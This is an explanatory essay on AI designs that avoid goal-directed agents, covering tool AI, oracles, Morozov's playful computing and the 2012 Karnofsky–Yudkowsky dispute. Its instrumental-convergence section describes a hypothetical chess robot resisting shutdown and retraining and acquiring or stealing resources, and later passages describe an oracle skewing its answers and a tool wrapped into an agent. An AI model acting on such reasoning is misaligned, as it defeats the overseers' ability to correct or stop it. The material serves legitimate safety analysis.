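# AI without goal-directed agents: tools, cooperative and playful systems, and utopian proposals

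## What a goal-directed agent is and why AI was expected to be one

A goal-directed agent, such as a person, has preferences about how the world turns out and chooses its actions to bring those outcomes about. Much of the theory of advanced AI assumes that sufficiently capable machines will also be goal-directed agents, and many of the best-known warnings about AI depend on that assumption. Since the 1950s, engineers, philosophers and AI-safety researchers have also proposed other kinds of machines, including programs that work out an answer and leave a person to act on it, models that continue a text while a person steers, and systems meant for cooperation or play. Other writers have started with a description of a good future with AI, often without specifying the machine.

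To see how the kinds of machine differ, suppose a woman asks each one to help her cross a city for a two o'clock meeting.

Suppose a woman needs to get to a meeting. A tool computes several routes, shows them on a map with their expected times, and leaves the choice to her. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had Google Maps in mind when he proposed "tool AI" in 2012. An oracle only answers questions. If she asks for the quickest way, it gives her a tram number and a departure time. A genie carries out an order, such as driving her there, and then waits for the next one. An agent pursues a standing goal, such as her punctuality, without waiting to be asked. It reads her calendar, books a car for 1:20, and changes the route when a bridge closes. It might also write to the other people at the meeting to push it back, if that served the goal.

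A person working with a language model types a few lines about the trip, has the model continue them in five or six directions, discards the continuations that go off topic or mention a tram line that doesn't exist, and carries on from the one that gave her an idea. The model supplies possibilities, but the goal of arriving by two is hers. This method is more useful for working out what to say at the meeting than for catching a tram. *Cyborgism*, an essay on speeding up AI-safety research, recommends working with language models in roughly this way.

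The labels "agent", "genie" and "oracle" follow *Janus Simulators* (Alexander, 2023), which summarises categories that AI theorists had argued over for years before language models arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses "sovereign" for an AI that acts on its own to pursue long-range objectives. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that there is a fine line between a genie and a sovereign. For example, a genie ordered to keep someone punctual for the rest of their life would be an agent.

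### Optimisers, utility functions and degrees of goal-directedness

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can rank its actions by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the action. Suppose an agent's utility is minus the minutes it spends travelling. A tram that always takes 30 minutes has an expected utility of −30. A taxi that takes 20 minutes four times in five, and 60 minutes when traffic is bad, has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28, so the agent takes the taxi. An agent that cared mostly about never being late would have a different utility function and might well take the tram.

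An optimiser is any system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. The route planner is an optimiser because it compares paths through a stored map and returns the fastest. Its measure concerns the map, so it would return the same path even if the woman stayed in bed. A goal-directed agent is an optimiser whose measure concerns the state of the world, here whether she gets to the meeting. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a causal test, from work by Kenton and colleagues, that distinguishes such agents from other optimisers. Under this test, a system is agentic if it would act differently if its actions had different consequences. If every driver in the city began doing the reverse of what the planner displayed, the planner would still display the fastest route, whereas an agent whose goal was for the drivers to arrive early would start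 displaying the slowest.

Most systems fall somewhere between these poles, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure the degree. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it treats a system as having a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps an observer predict what the system does. Suppose a mouse must go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The method models a cheese-seeker at every level of competence, from random to perfect, and picks the model that best fits the mouse. The model's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The best-fitting model scores −0.50 and a coin flip scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a single choice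 between two options. A mouse that moves at random gets zero, as does any system with respect to an outcome it cannot affect.

A language model's behaviour can be just as mixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a grid, where it had to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The model was therefore not purely pursuing the goal square, though a system with no goal would hardly have got through the door every time.

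Some philosophers doubt that such measurements capture a property of the system itself. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and that in a simple maze all three predict the same steps. The paper concludes that a score reflects how well an observer's formal model fits the system, and that goal-directedness has no objective measure. This objection seems right about *which* goal a system has. It is weaker against comparisons between systems, because a mouse that always finds the cheese scores higher than one that wanders under any of those descriptions. Most of the proposals that follow need only such a comparison.

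### Why the agent became the default

Early AI research was about reaching goals almost by definition. In 1957 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant to handle any problem that a person could state formally. It used means-ends analysis. The program compared the present state with the goal state, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation had an unmet precondition, meeting it became a subgoal, and the program applied the same procedure to the subgoal.

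A reimplementation by the programmer Kjellerstrand plans a school run this way. The goal is to get the son to school by car, but the car needs a battery, so the plan is to look up the repair shop's number, phone the shop, explain the problem, pay, have the battery installed, and then drive. The system includes the phone call and the payment because they are needed to get the son to school, not because the programmer told it to value telephones or money.

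The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, writing in Boston Review (2024), traces this focus on goals to two sources. One is cybernetics, the mid-century study of feedback and control, whose founders were struck that a thermostat or a guided missile could behave as if it had a purpose. The other is the government, corporate and military bodies that funded the research. They employed many clerical workers on tasks with fixed ends, where mistakes were expensive, and they wanted those tasks automated. Morozov says the focus on goals extended even to early neural networks, since engineers had to give them a clear target to train towards.

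Training a network towards a target makes the training process an optimiser, since it adjusts the network until its errors are few. It doesn't follow that the finished network has preferences about the world. The General Problem Solver was not much of an agent either. It searched for a plan inside a formal description, and somebody else had to carry the plan out. Later researchers inherited from the early programs a habit of treating intelligence as finding means to given ends.

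Decision theory supplied the ideal form of that habit. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) applied the result to machines in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever becoming better off by its own standards. Rivals can exploit such loops for profit. Omohundro expected that a machine able to inspect and rewrite its own code would find and remove its inconsistencies, and so end up close to the rational agent of economics, whatever its engineers had started from. In 2008 it was natural to believe that consistency pushes capable systems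 towards having goals, and this made the agent look like the end point of all AI development. Whether consistency really has that effect became a long dispute from 2018 onwards.

### Instrumental convergence

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) examines what agents do, using the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players.

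A robot whose utility function counts only chess wins has a reason to avoid being unplugged, because it can't win games while it is off. If it expects to win a thousand more games by staying on, cutting the chance of being unplugged today from 10% to 5% is worth fifty games, so it will act to do this unless the action would lose it more than fifty games elsewhere. Nothing in its utility function counts against harming the person who reaches for the plug. The robot would also resist being rewritten to play checkers as well, because it judges the rewrite by its current utility function, and splitting its time would mean winning less chess. It has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors, and to steal both if theft works. It also has a reason to improve itself early, since better search algorithms would help for as long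 as it runs.

This reasoning hardly depends on chess. An agent built to prove theorems or make paperclips would arrive at the same subgoals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. A modest goal may not prevent this. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, if no other action would serve its goal better.

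Bostrom adds many qualifications. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise believable. It might not need more intelligence if it can get expert advice, and it might leave resources alone if collecting them would use up more than it gains or if competitors already hold them. He also avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and nearly everyone has reason to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do so.

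Ordinary chess programs show none of this behaviour because they search over board positions, which don't include the program's own power supply. The argument applies only to a system that represents itself as part of the world, has a goal that extends some way into the future, and can act to achieve it.

Where those conditions hold, an agent has reason, even without malice, to prevent people from switching it off or changing it, which are the usual remedies for faulty software. This explains why people who worry about advanced AI worry mostly about agents. Bostrom pairs the thesis with a second one, orthogonality, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to have decent goals. He also points out that such an agent might behave well for years because cooperation served its goal, and stop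 once cooperation no longer did.

### What an alternative can remove

An engineer who accepts all this can still choose not to build the chess robot. The engineer could remove three things from its design, and they are easy to confuse.

The most obvious is the power to act. A robot with no arm and no network connection can only print its next move. Tools and oracles are restricted in this way, but we can't infer much from this restriction about how they work inside. *Superintelligence 15* observes that an oracle might be a mere tool or a full rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer questions. If the woman's route oracle were such an agent and wanted her off the motorway, it could act through its answers by exaggerating the delays there.

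An engineer can instead remove the system's preferences about outcomes. A system without such preferences has no reason to stay switched on or acquire money, but it can still act on its own. Another example from the same guide is an AI that reads scientific papers all day and writes readable books about them, with no human in the loop and without trying to bring about any particular result.

The third candidate is the single fixed objective. The chess robot resisted being switched to checkers because its utility function permanently valued only chess. A machine that was still trying to learn what its user wanted would have less reason to resist correction, since each correction would give it evidence about the user's wishes. It would still choose its actions for their results.

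Later proposals differ in which of these they give up. Karnofsky said his tools had neither the power to act nor any wants. Cyborgism leaves the preferences to the human user, while designs for cooperative AI mostly keep an agent and loosen its objective. An objection that defeats one of these proposals may not defeat the others, and much of the literature mistakenly treats them as one idea.

All of these are design proposals, which specify what the machine is. A utopian proposal describes what the future is like, or what arrangements might lead to a good one. Many texts offer only one of the two. *Cyborgism* explains in detail how a researcher should work with a language model, but its stated aim is to get as much useful thinking as possible done before humanity loses control to some powerful agent, and it doesn't present that as a utopia. Morozov poses what he calls a "radically utopian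 question" about the more democratic technology that computer scientists might have developed without the Cold War, but a reader could accept his politics without learning what to build. This omission matters most in the grander visions. Someone who promises cures for most diseases and a three-day working week may never mention whether the machines responsible are tools used by doctors and officials or agents that run the hospitals themselves.

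## Computing for craft and play: an alternative from the 1950s and its revival

In 1953, four years before the General Problem Solver, the *Colorado Quarterly* published an essay on craftsmanship by Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist. Storm had died in December 1941, electrocuted while installing a transmitter for the US Army, and never saw a digital computer. In the late 1960s a few technologists, many with ties to MIT, used his essay as a guide to what computers could be for. Morozov returned to it in "The AI We Deserve", which traces AI's focus on goals to cybernetics and Cold War funding and was published in Boston Review in 2024 with eight replies. Morozov complains that other critics argue over whether to accept or refuse AI and hardly ask what else computing might have become. He draws on Storm's essay to begin answering that question.

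### Design and eolithism

Storm distinguished two ways of making things. Design starts from a goal, such as a building, and picks the materials that serve it best. Eolithism starts from whatever is at hand and finds a use for it. The word comes from eoliths, stones that people in the Stone Age supposedly picked up and reworked a little, though modern archaeologists mostly attribute their shapes to weathering and chance breakage. Storm imagines a man strolling through a field of stones, well fed and "thinking preferably about nothing at all", who notices one that would nearly do as a spearhead. His project of making a spear begins then. If the shaping goes wrong, he can find another use for the stone.

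A designer fixes the goal and changes the materials, whereas Storm's wanderer already has the stone and can change the goal. Storm thought that engineering schools trained people out of eolithism and that mass production left them longing for it. His modern example is the junkman. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw something similar in children playing with toys, but as Morozov points out, Storm didn't treat eolithism as a phase that people outgrow.

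Two people could arrive at much the same software by these different routes. Suppose a student has to pass a German exam in June. She tells an AI coding agent to write a vocabulary trainer for the 2,000 words on the syllabus, picks the cheaper of two voice services, and judges the result by her marks on practice papers. If one version produces charming stories but doesn't improve her marks, she drops it. This is design, because she settled the goal and the test of success before she typed anything.

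Morozov built his own language app more eolithically. While using an AI service, he noticed a feature that made him wonder whether he could link it to two others. He can't program, so he had ChatGPT write the code. In less than an afternoon he had an app that writes short stories around the words he keeps forgetting and adds audio. It produced sixty stories in six languages in fifteen minutes. He hadn't been looking for a more efficient way to study. He compares the AI service to the stone and ChatGPT to the workshop where he found out what the stone was good for. The Loom interface, which displays many continuations of a text for a person to choose from, suits the same way of working.

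The musician Brian Eno got much less out of tools of this kind. In *AI's Walking Dog*, his reply to Morozov, he describes trying several AIs for writing songs and making pictures, and feeling both intrigued and bored. To get anything surprising, he had to write prompts that ruled out every cliché, even forbidding a rhyme between "moon" and "June", and then filter the results heavily. He had preferred his earlier experiments with Markov chains, simple programs that choose each item at random, with odds that depend on the previous one. For Eno, much of the pleasure of art is in the making. A model that returns a finished song has already done the part he wanted to do himself, whereas Storm's stone still needed work.

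In another reply, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders defend problem solving and question whether Morozov's app is an example of aimlessness, pointing out that he was using AI for the explicit goal of learning languages. Morozov answers that the wanderer has long-term projects and problems, and that Storm himself described the stones as "strongly suggestive of the end in view".

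This answer narrows the distinction considerably. Storm's man presumably hunts already, and Morozov had been studying languages for over twenty years. Eolithism leaves open the immediate project and how a person interprets the larger aim. The remaining difference is real, but it is one of degree. The student and Morozov both want better German, but only Morozov could change what he does next because of a charming story.

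Morozov calls the wanderer's capacity "ecological reason", and he doesn't think a machine can have it. A stone suggests different things to different people, depending on their lives and projects, so asking a machine for ecological reason is like giving it a Rorschach test. It will produce answers, but they will be hollow because nothing in the machine's history makes the inkblot mean anything to it. He therefore asks whether AI can help *people* to exercise ecological reason. Even if he is right that a machine's answers are hollow, that does little to limit such help. A model's suggestion that an odd stone would make a good doorstop can be useful to someone with a door that slams, even if the stone means nothing to the model.

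Morozov is more worried about who owns the tools. One of the three services he uses costs $99 a month, and OpenAI charges for every query, even a request for the capital of the UK. A company paid by the query has no reason to help thousands of language learners reuse one another's stories. He compares this to a private owner charging admission to the stonefield.

### The laboratory on Lewis Wharf

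Storm's essay had already inspired one attempt to build such technology. In the late 1960s Warren Brodey, a psychiatrist who had left his practice for MIT, and his collaborator Avery Johnson set up the Environmental Ecology Lab on Boston's waterfront with private money. *What if AI sought not to simulate or automate humans* quotes at length from Morozov's Financial Times essay about them. Brodey and Johnson objected to treating computers as slaves that repeat whatever task they are given. They wanted machines to be more like craftsmen, who explore, sometimes dispute their instructions, and teach the customer something.

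They called this "responsiveness" and contrasted it with how a thermostat works. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a preset value, and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. A film service that learns what someone likes and supplies more of it works on much the same principle. Brodey and Johnson wanted technology that would instead change the viewer's preferences, for example by leading them to appreciate a genre they had always avoided. The lab's projects included a dancing suit, a restraint blanket, and mattresses and chairs that responded to the person using them. In 2014 Morozov asked Brodey whether the furniture was supposed to find each user's ideal position. Brodey said it wasn't: "There is no ideal anything, because we are constantly changing."

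This makes a responsive machine hard to test. Anyone can check a thermostat against a thermometer, but if a chair is meant to help its user discover new ways of sitting, no score fixed beforehand will show whether it works. Training a neural network to be responsive would be hard for the same reason, since training needs a target. A machine that disputes its instructions also needs some basis for doing so, such as a view of what would be good for the customer. The craftsman machine may therefore still have a goal, though a looser one than the slave machine's, and more freedom in pursuing it.

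Some contemporaries found the idea sinister. Morozov recounts in *A Sense of Rebellion*, his 2024 podcast about the lab, that the architectural historian Sibyl Moholy-Nagy compared the "intelligent systems" in Brodey's 1967 article *Soft Architecture* to the Gestapo and the CIA. The comparison was exaggerated, but a room does have to observe its occupants closely to respond to them.

The lab lasted eighteen months. Morozov writes that it began with utopian optimism but ran into conflicts, and that Peter Oser, another key member, questioned its viability as the team prepared its final presentation in 1969. By 1971 the project had moved to Johnson's quarry in the New Hampshire woods, where a commune called Ecology, Tool & Toy planned to manufacture mostly toys. In its manifesto, the commune reviewed the mistakes made in Boston. Brodey later left the United States and by 1978 was a committed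 Maoist at a Norwegian iron foundry, while Johnson's politics moved in the opposite direction.

Morozov attributes the failure mainly to politics. The founders were antiwar rebels who refused to work with the corporate, government and military backers of early AI, which he calls the "Efficiency Lobby", and they took no practical steps to find other support. In his podcast, he also blames the founders' outsized personalities, and one episode discusses whether the lab's real purpose was to let Brodey repair the troubled lives of Johnson and Oser. Because the lab's collapse has so many possible causes, it is weak evidence about whether responsive machines can work.

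Others took up the ideas with better funding. Nicholas Negroponte, an architecture professor who knew the founders, cited Storm in a 1970 book and went on to establish the MIT Media Lab with corporate and Pentagon money. Morozov thinks the lab reduced playfulness to "interactivity" and "smartness", which were selling points for gadgets. He is nearly as critical of Seymour Papert, an AI pioneer at MIT who turned to children's education and whose efforts culminated in the failed One Laptop per Child programme. Papert saw that an obsession with efficiency put children off computers, but in Morozov's view he sought a technical solution to a partly political problem.

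Morozov prefers examples from Latin America in the 1970s. Project Cybersyn, in Salvador Allende's Chile, was meant to give workers who had become managers the statistics and displays they needed to run major industries. It lasted until a coup ended Allende's government. In Argentina, the scientist Oscar Varsavsky proposed "numerical experimentation", in which a computer would work out the consequences and costs of several styles of national development, including "hippie", "authoritarian", "company-centric" and "people-centric". Citizens would then choose among these styles. Varsavsky's computer is an ordinary tool that calculates and displays, but Morozov considers the scheme an alternative because it lets the public argue about the ends.

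### Augmentation and the Coordinator

A more successful tradition also let people choose the goals. "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, proposed that people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. Licklider, who directed computing research at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped to fund Douglas Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center. Engelbart wanted computers to extend people's ability to grasp complicated problems, and his group developed the mouse and early hypertext.

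Augmentation seems closer to design than to eolithism, because the person arrives with a goal and the machine speeds up the work. But Licklider also wanted computers to help people formulate problems, and someone who can try an idea on a screen and see the result at once may well end up with a different problem from the one they began with. Personal computing left plenty of room for that kind of tinkering.

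Defence funding also complicates Morozov's history. In another of the replies, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, points out that it paid for Licklider's programme. In Tang's account, computing narrowed after antiwar feeling led Congress to stop the military from funding basic research. ARPA then had to concentrate on weapons performance, which suited the AI researchers. Licklider sympathised with the protesters but warned in 1979 that if the government abandoned networking, corporate monopolies would take over.

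John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said the field would have grown much more slowly if it had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and psychologists to fund it. This supports Morozov's claim that military patrons sheltered AI from other disciplines, but it doesn't show that they made the field focus on goals. ARPA was also paying Engelbart to do something quite different, and according to Morozov's own podcast, even the Boston lab had an "intellectual godfather" who was an insider of the national security state. In his published answer to Tang, Morozov disputes her admiration for Japanese manufacturing and India's digital infrastructure, which he thinks serve capitalist ends, but he doesn't address the point about ARPA. Cold War funding probably favoured some kinds of AI, but it can't fully explain the field's focus on goals.

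The computer scientist Terry Winograd moved from AI to augmentation in the 1980s. He wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) with Fernando Flores, the former Chilean minister who had commissioned Cybersyn. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) takes from the book the idea of "ontological design", that people invent technologies which in turn change them. Winograd and Flores also collaborated on the Coordinator, a program for workplace messages. A manager who wrote "Can you send me the March figures by Friday?" would label the message a request. A colleague who agreed would send the reply as a promise, and both could track whether it was kept.

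Critics accused the Coordinator of strengthening managers' control over their staff. Morozov adds that it kept to the old way of thinking, because it was still a means of reaching defined goals. Winograd replied that although the marketing promised efficiency, its purpose was to make people state their commitments to one another explicitly. Both descriptions could be true, because a record of who promised what helps colleagues rely on each other and also helps a boss check up on them. Which use prevails depends largely on who can read the record. Morozov allows that a social movement could have used the Coordinator, and thinks it would have suited the civil rights movement better than Occupy Wall Street.

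The Coordinator had no preferences about the world and took no action of its own, so it wasn't a goal-directed agent by the definitions AI-safety researchers use. Morozov objects to people using it to pursue ends that their organisation had already fixed. Replacing an AI agent with a tool wouldn't meet that objection, since an office can pursue its quarterly targets just as single-mindedly with a spreadsheet. A person could also use a highly goal-directed agent to explore, by giving it small jobs to see what turned up, though the dangers of instrumental convergence would remain.

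### Play, care and money

Winograd also wrote one of the eight replies, *Machines of Caring Grace*. He found the wanderer less appealing than Morozov did, though he accepted that playful alternatives existed from the beginning. In 1953, the year of Storm's essay, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood built Musicolour, a machine that turned a musician's playing into a display of coloured light. It learned from the performer, and the display influenced the performer in turn. Pask reported that performers could achieve effects with it that they couldn't achieve alone.

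But Winograd doubts that play is the right goal, and thinks Morozov's choice between efficiency and playfulness leaves out care. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn", and says this is as true of language models as of older programs. Bureaucracies have the same defect by design. A clerk who says "I understand your concern, but the rules say that you have to..." works in a system built to keep personal judgement out. Winograd thinks a world full of uncaring playful machines would be no improvement, and would rather ask which systems help people care for one another.

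In his reply, *Cultivating Meaning*, Morozov says that he was never asking for playful AI like Musicolour. He wants a "non-AI project" that would use some of the same technologies, along with other social and cultural resources, to help people find more things meaningful. Care is central to this project, because noticing what a stone could be and noticing that a neighbour needs help are both responses to what the world presents. On this reading, he and Winograd differ mainly in emphasis. But the reply concedes more than it seems to, because Morozov's alternative is no longer a kind of machine, and an engineer who fully agreed with him would still have to decide what to build.

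Winograd has remained focused on human relationships since then. In his October talk *What’s up with AI*, Winograd (2025) lists the displacement of human interaction and the abandonment of responsibility among his current concerns, and complains that arguments over whether AI will be a saviour or an apocalypse distract from them.

Several of the other replies ask who would fund Morozov's project or force its adoption. The journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. wants a public investment authority to compete with venture capital. Schneier and Sanders cite BLOOM, a language model that a research collaboration built on public computers with freely licensed data, as evidence that non-corporate AI is possible. Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, points to the Hollywood screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. They first refused to let the studios generate scripts, and through that refusal won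 the right to decide how AI enters their own writing for the three years of the contract. As Merchant admits, their union is unusually powerful, and a freelance illustrator has no comparable way to refuse.

Morozov had defended open-ended experiment against demands that a technology be justified in advance. In a later exchange, *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, raised the harder economic problem that experiments compete for scarce resources. A small community project needs little money, but an AI system for a city's schools or clinics takes specialised staff, computing power and energy that the city could have used for something else. Storm's wanderer never faces this choice because his stones are free. Eolithism seems a good way to find out what a cheap technology can do, but it seems to offer little help in deciding whether a city should buy an expensive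 one.

### Who is playing?

Researchers who build creative tools have treated play as something engineers can design for. In *Designing for Playfulness in Human-AI Authoring Tools*, Liapis, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2023) observe that people often use image generators and similar programs playfully, even though the designers had efficient work in mind. They define playfulness as an exploratory, open and somewhat subversive attitude that isn't tied to a task. The paper came out of a four-day research meeting in January 2023 and reports no new experiments, so it relies on earlier studies for evidence.

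Those studies give it moderate support. In a survey by Patrick Bateson and Daniel Nettle, people who considered themselves playful also believed that they came up with new ideas. This links two self-descriptions, but doesn't show that a more playful tool would make anyone more creative. Studies of text-to-image generators found that even professional artists and designers used them especially for inspiration. Drawing on research on a tool for designing game levels, Liapis and colleagues noted that people often spend longer with such tools when they engage with the AI's contributions. The extra time might mean that people enjoyed themselves, or that the suggestions took a while to sort out. None of this tests the paper's prediction that designing for play would improve both the experience and the finished work.

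Liapis and colleagues propose three places for playfulness, including the interface and the exchange between person and machine. In Google's *Quick, Draw!*, a person has twenty seconds to sketch an object while the program calls out guesses, and the short limit signals that nobody should take the drawing too seriously. The exchange can be playful when a program works from only the top half of a picture and completes the rest, or judges an engineering sketch with a model trained on children's books. Eno said he would like something similar from AI, a system that spots patterns in his work and nudges him somewhere unfamiliar.

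The remaining place is the algorithm, where "play" has a more technical meaning. The paper suggests rewarding a system for curiosity, or having it search for novelty and surprise. Such a program is still an optimiser, but it optimises for how much a result differs from earlier ones. Pure novelty quickly becomes tiresome to work with, so the paper also recommends methods that look for both varied and good results and infer what the user is trying to do. Even a program meant to misread the user's intentions in interesting ways may need a fairly accurate idea of them.

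So play describes the user best. Storm's man could play with a stone that offered only its shape, while Eno was bored by software far more elaborate than his Markov chains. An interface can make play easier by keeping the consequences of mistakes small and leaving something for the person to finish. Calling the machine playful reveals little about whether it is a goal-directed agent. A program that searches for unusual drawings would no more resist being switched off than an ordinary chess program would. But a robot that valued new experiences, and could plan to get them, would have the same motives as Omohundro's chess robot.

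## The dispute over tool AI, from 2012

Holden Karnofsky wanted machines to leave decisions to people because he thought it was safer. He did not object to efficiency, or to users coming to the computer with a fixed goal. In 2012 his charity evaluator, GiveWell, was considering the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on "Friendly AI", by which it meant an agent whose goals would stay good for humanity even after it had rewritten its own code many times. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute to donors. One of his main objections was that it had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent, and so was promoting a more dangerous kind of AI than anyone needed to build.

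### A planner with no wants

The idea grew out of a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, and several weeks of emails afterwards. The published exchange, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), discusses what Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can handle almost any intellectual task). Karnofsky wrote out a short program for it. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, then goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the best action so far. It then displays the best action and its predicted consequences. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

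A tool and an agent could share every step except the last. Karnofsky wrote, in the part of his critique that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises it for a person. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution.

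Suppose a city's transport department asks such a tool how to cut bus delays by 20%. It displays a plan to close two streets to cars. The officials notice that ambulances use one of them, add a constraint, and run the tool again. The tool gains nothing if the officials accept its first plan, so it has no reason to hide the ambulance problem. Karnofsky meant this when he wrote that a tool has no overarching "want". It might rank a bad plan first by mistake, but he saw no reason to expect trickery. He thought this set his tool apart from the oracles he had read about, which were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents whose utility function rewarded helpful answers.

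Karnofsky also argued that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". His main evidence was that nearly all existing software could run as a tool. Even IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one aloud. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them.

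He also answered several objections. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, but he thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. If a tool needed more data, it could explain why and wait for permission. And if a team built an agent in order to beat its rivals, it would already be ignoring ordinary caution, so he doubted that it would slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness and saw security as the remedy.

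In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky called a tool AI "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, including superweapons. Tallinn added that anyone could turn the tool into an agent with a trivial "master" program, which could repeatedly query the tool for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send that data. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably easy. His argument for safety therefore covers a well-meaning user who wants honest advice, and it depends on keeping everyone else away from the tool.

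### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). His argument, with some points from the discussion underneath it, goes roughly as follows.

1. A planner can't examine every possible plan, as Karnofsky's short program does. Even a route planner tries promising roads first and may settle for a route that is nearly the best. The rules of the Rubik's Cube are completely known, but researchers needed about thirty years to produce a program that solves any position in at most twenty moves. For a problem like curing a disease, the resulting plan will depend on the goal and also on which plans the search finds easily.

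2. The search favours whatever scores well on the measure that the programmers wrote, and it gives no weight to anything they left out. A plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music. The program would warn the user about this only if it had some way of knowing that people value music. It can't simply list every effect, because any action has far too many.

3. A person may be unable to check the plan. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a search through billions of sequences of moves. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, a biologist can't confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

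4. Programmers could respond by requiring plans that the user can understand, but then the program has to model the user and choose explanations by their effect. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter on the forum LessWrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate.

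5. Designing a safe tool therefore takes much the same skills as designing a safe agent. Both need a model of the world and a goal precise enough to survive a powerful search. "Only make suggestions" is an English sentence, and someone still has to turn it into mathematics.

The difficulty of checking plans matters less when people can try them out. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells without understanding why it folds, and the city can close its two streets for a week. Yudkowsky's point is strongest for large plans that people can carry out only once, such as replacing a country's currency.

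The example of the patient assumes that the program chooses its words for their effect. Karnofsky proposed to avoid this by displaying results with a fixed procedure that has no utility function. Such a program would find treatments, rank them by cost and print the list, regardless of how the list made the patient feel. Yudkowsky doubted that any fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan. A program needs a model of what the listener cares about to decide which effects are worth mentioning, and it may also have to work out which statements the listener would misunderstand.

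Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both used AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, to argue their case. Karnofsky imagined a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it, and answer questions about it. People would adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its inputs by combining a huge range of possible programs, so nobody could tell which part of the calculation stood for a street or a person. AIXI's goal can refer only to those inputs, so a user couldn't give it a goal about the outside world.

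Karnofsky answered that he couldn't read Google Maps's calculations either, but he could get what he needed from the map on the screen. Yudkowsky then brought up the program that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. The program blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for finding out. Neither offered evidence about the Netflix program, though their disagreement depended on cases like it. Karnofsky expected programmers to keep finding displays that let people check what their programs recommend, while Yudkowsky expected this to become much harder as the programs became more intelligent.

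Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about whether software acts without human approval by default. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without it, as do factory robots and trading programs in their own work. Karnofsky's examples were programs that show their results to people, which are the ones people tend to notice.

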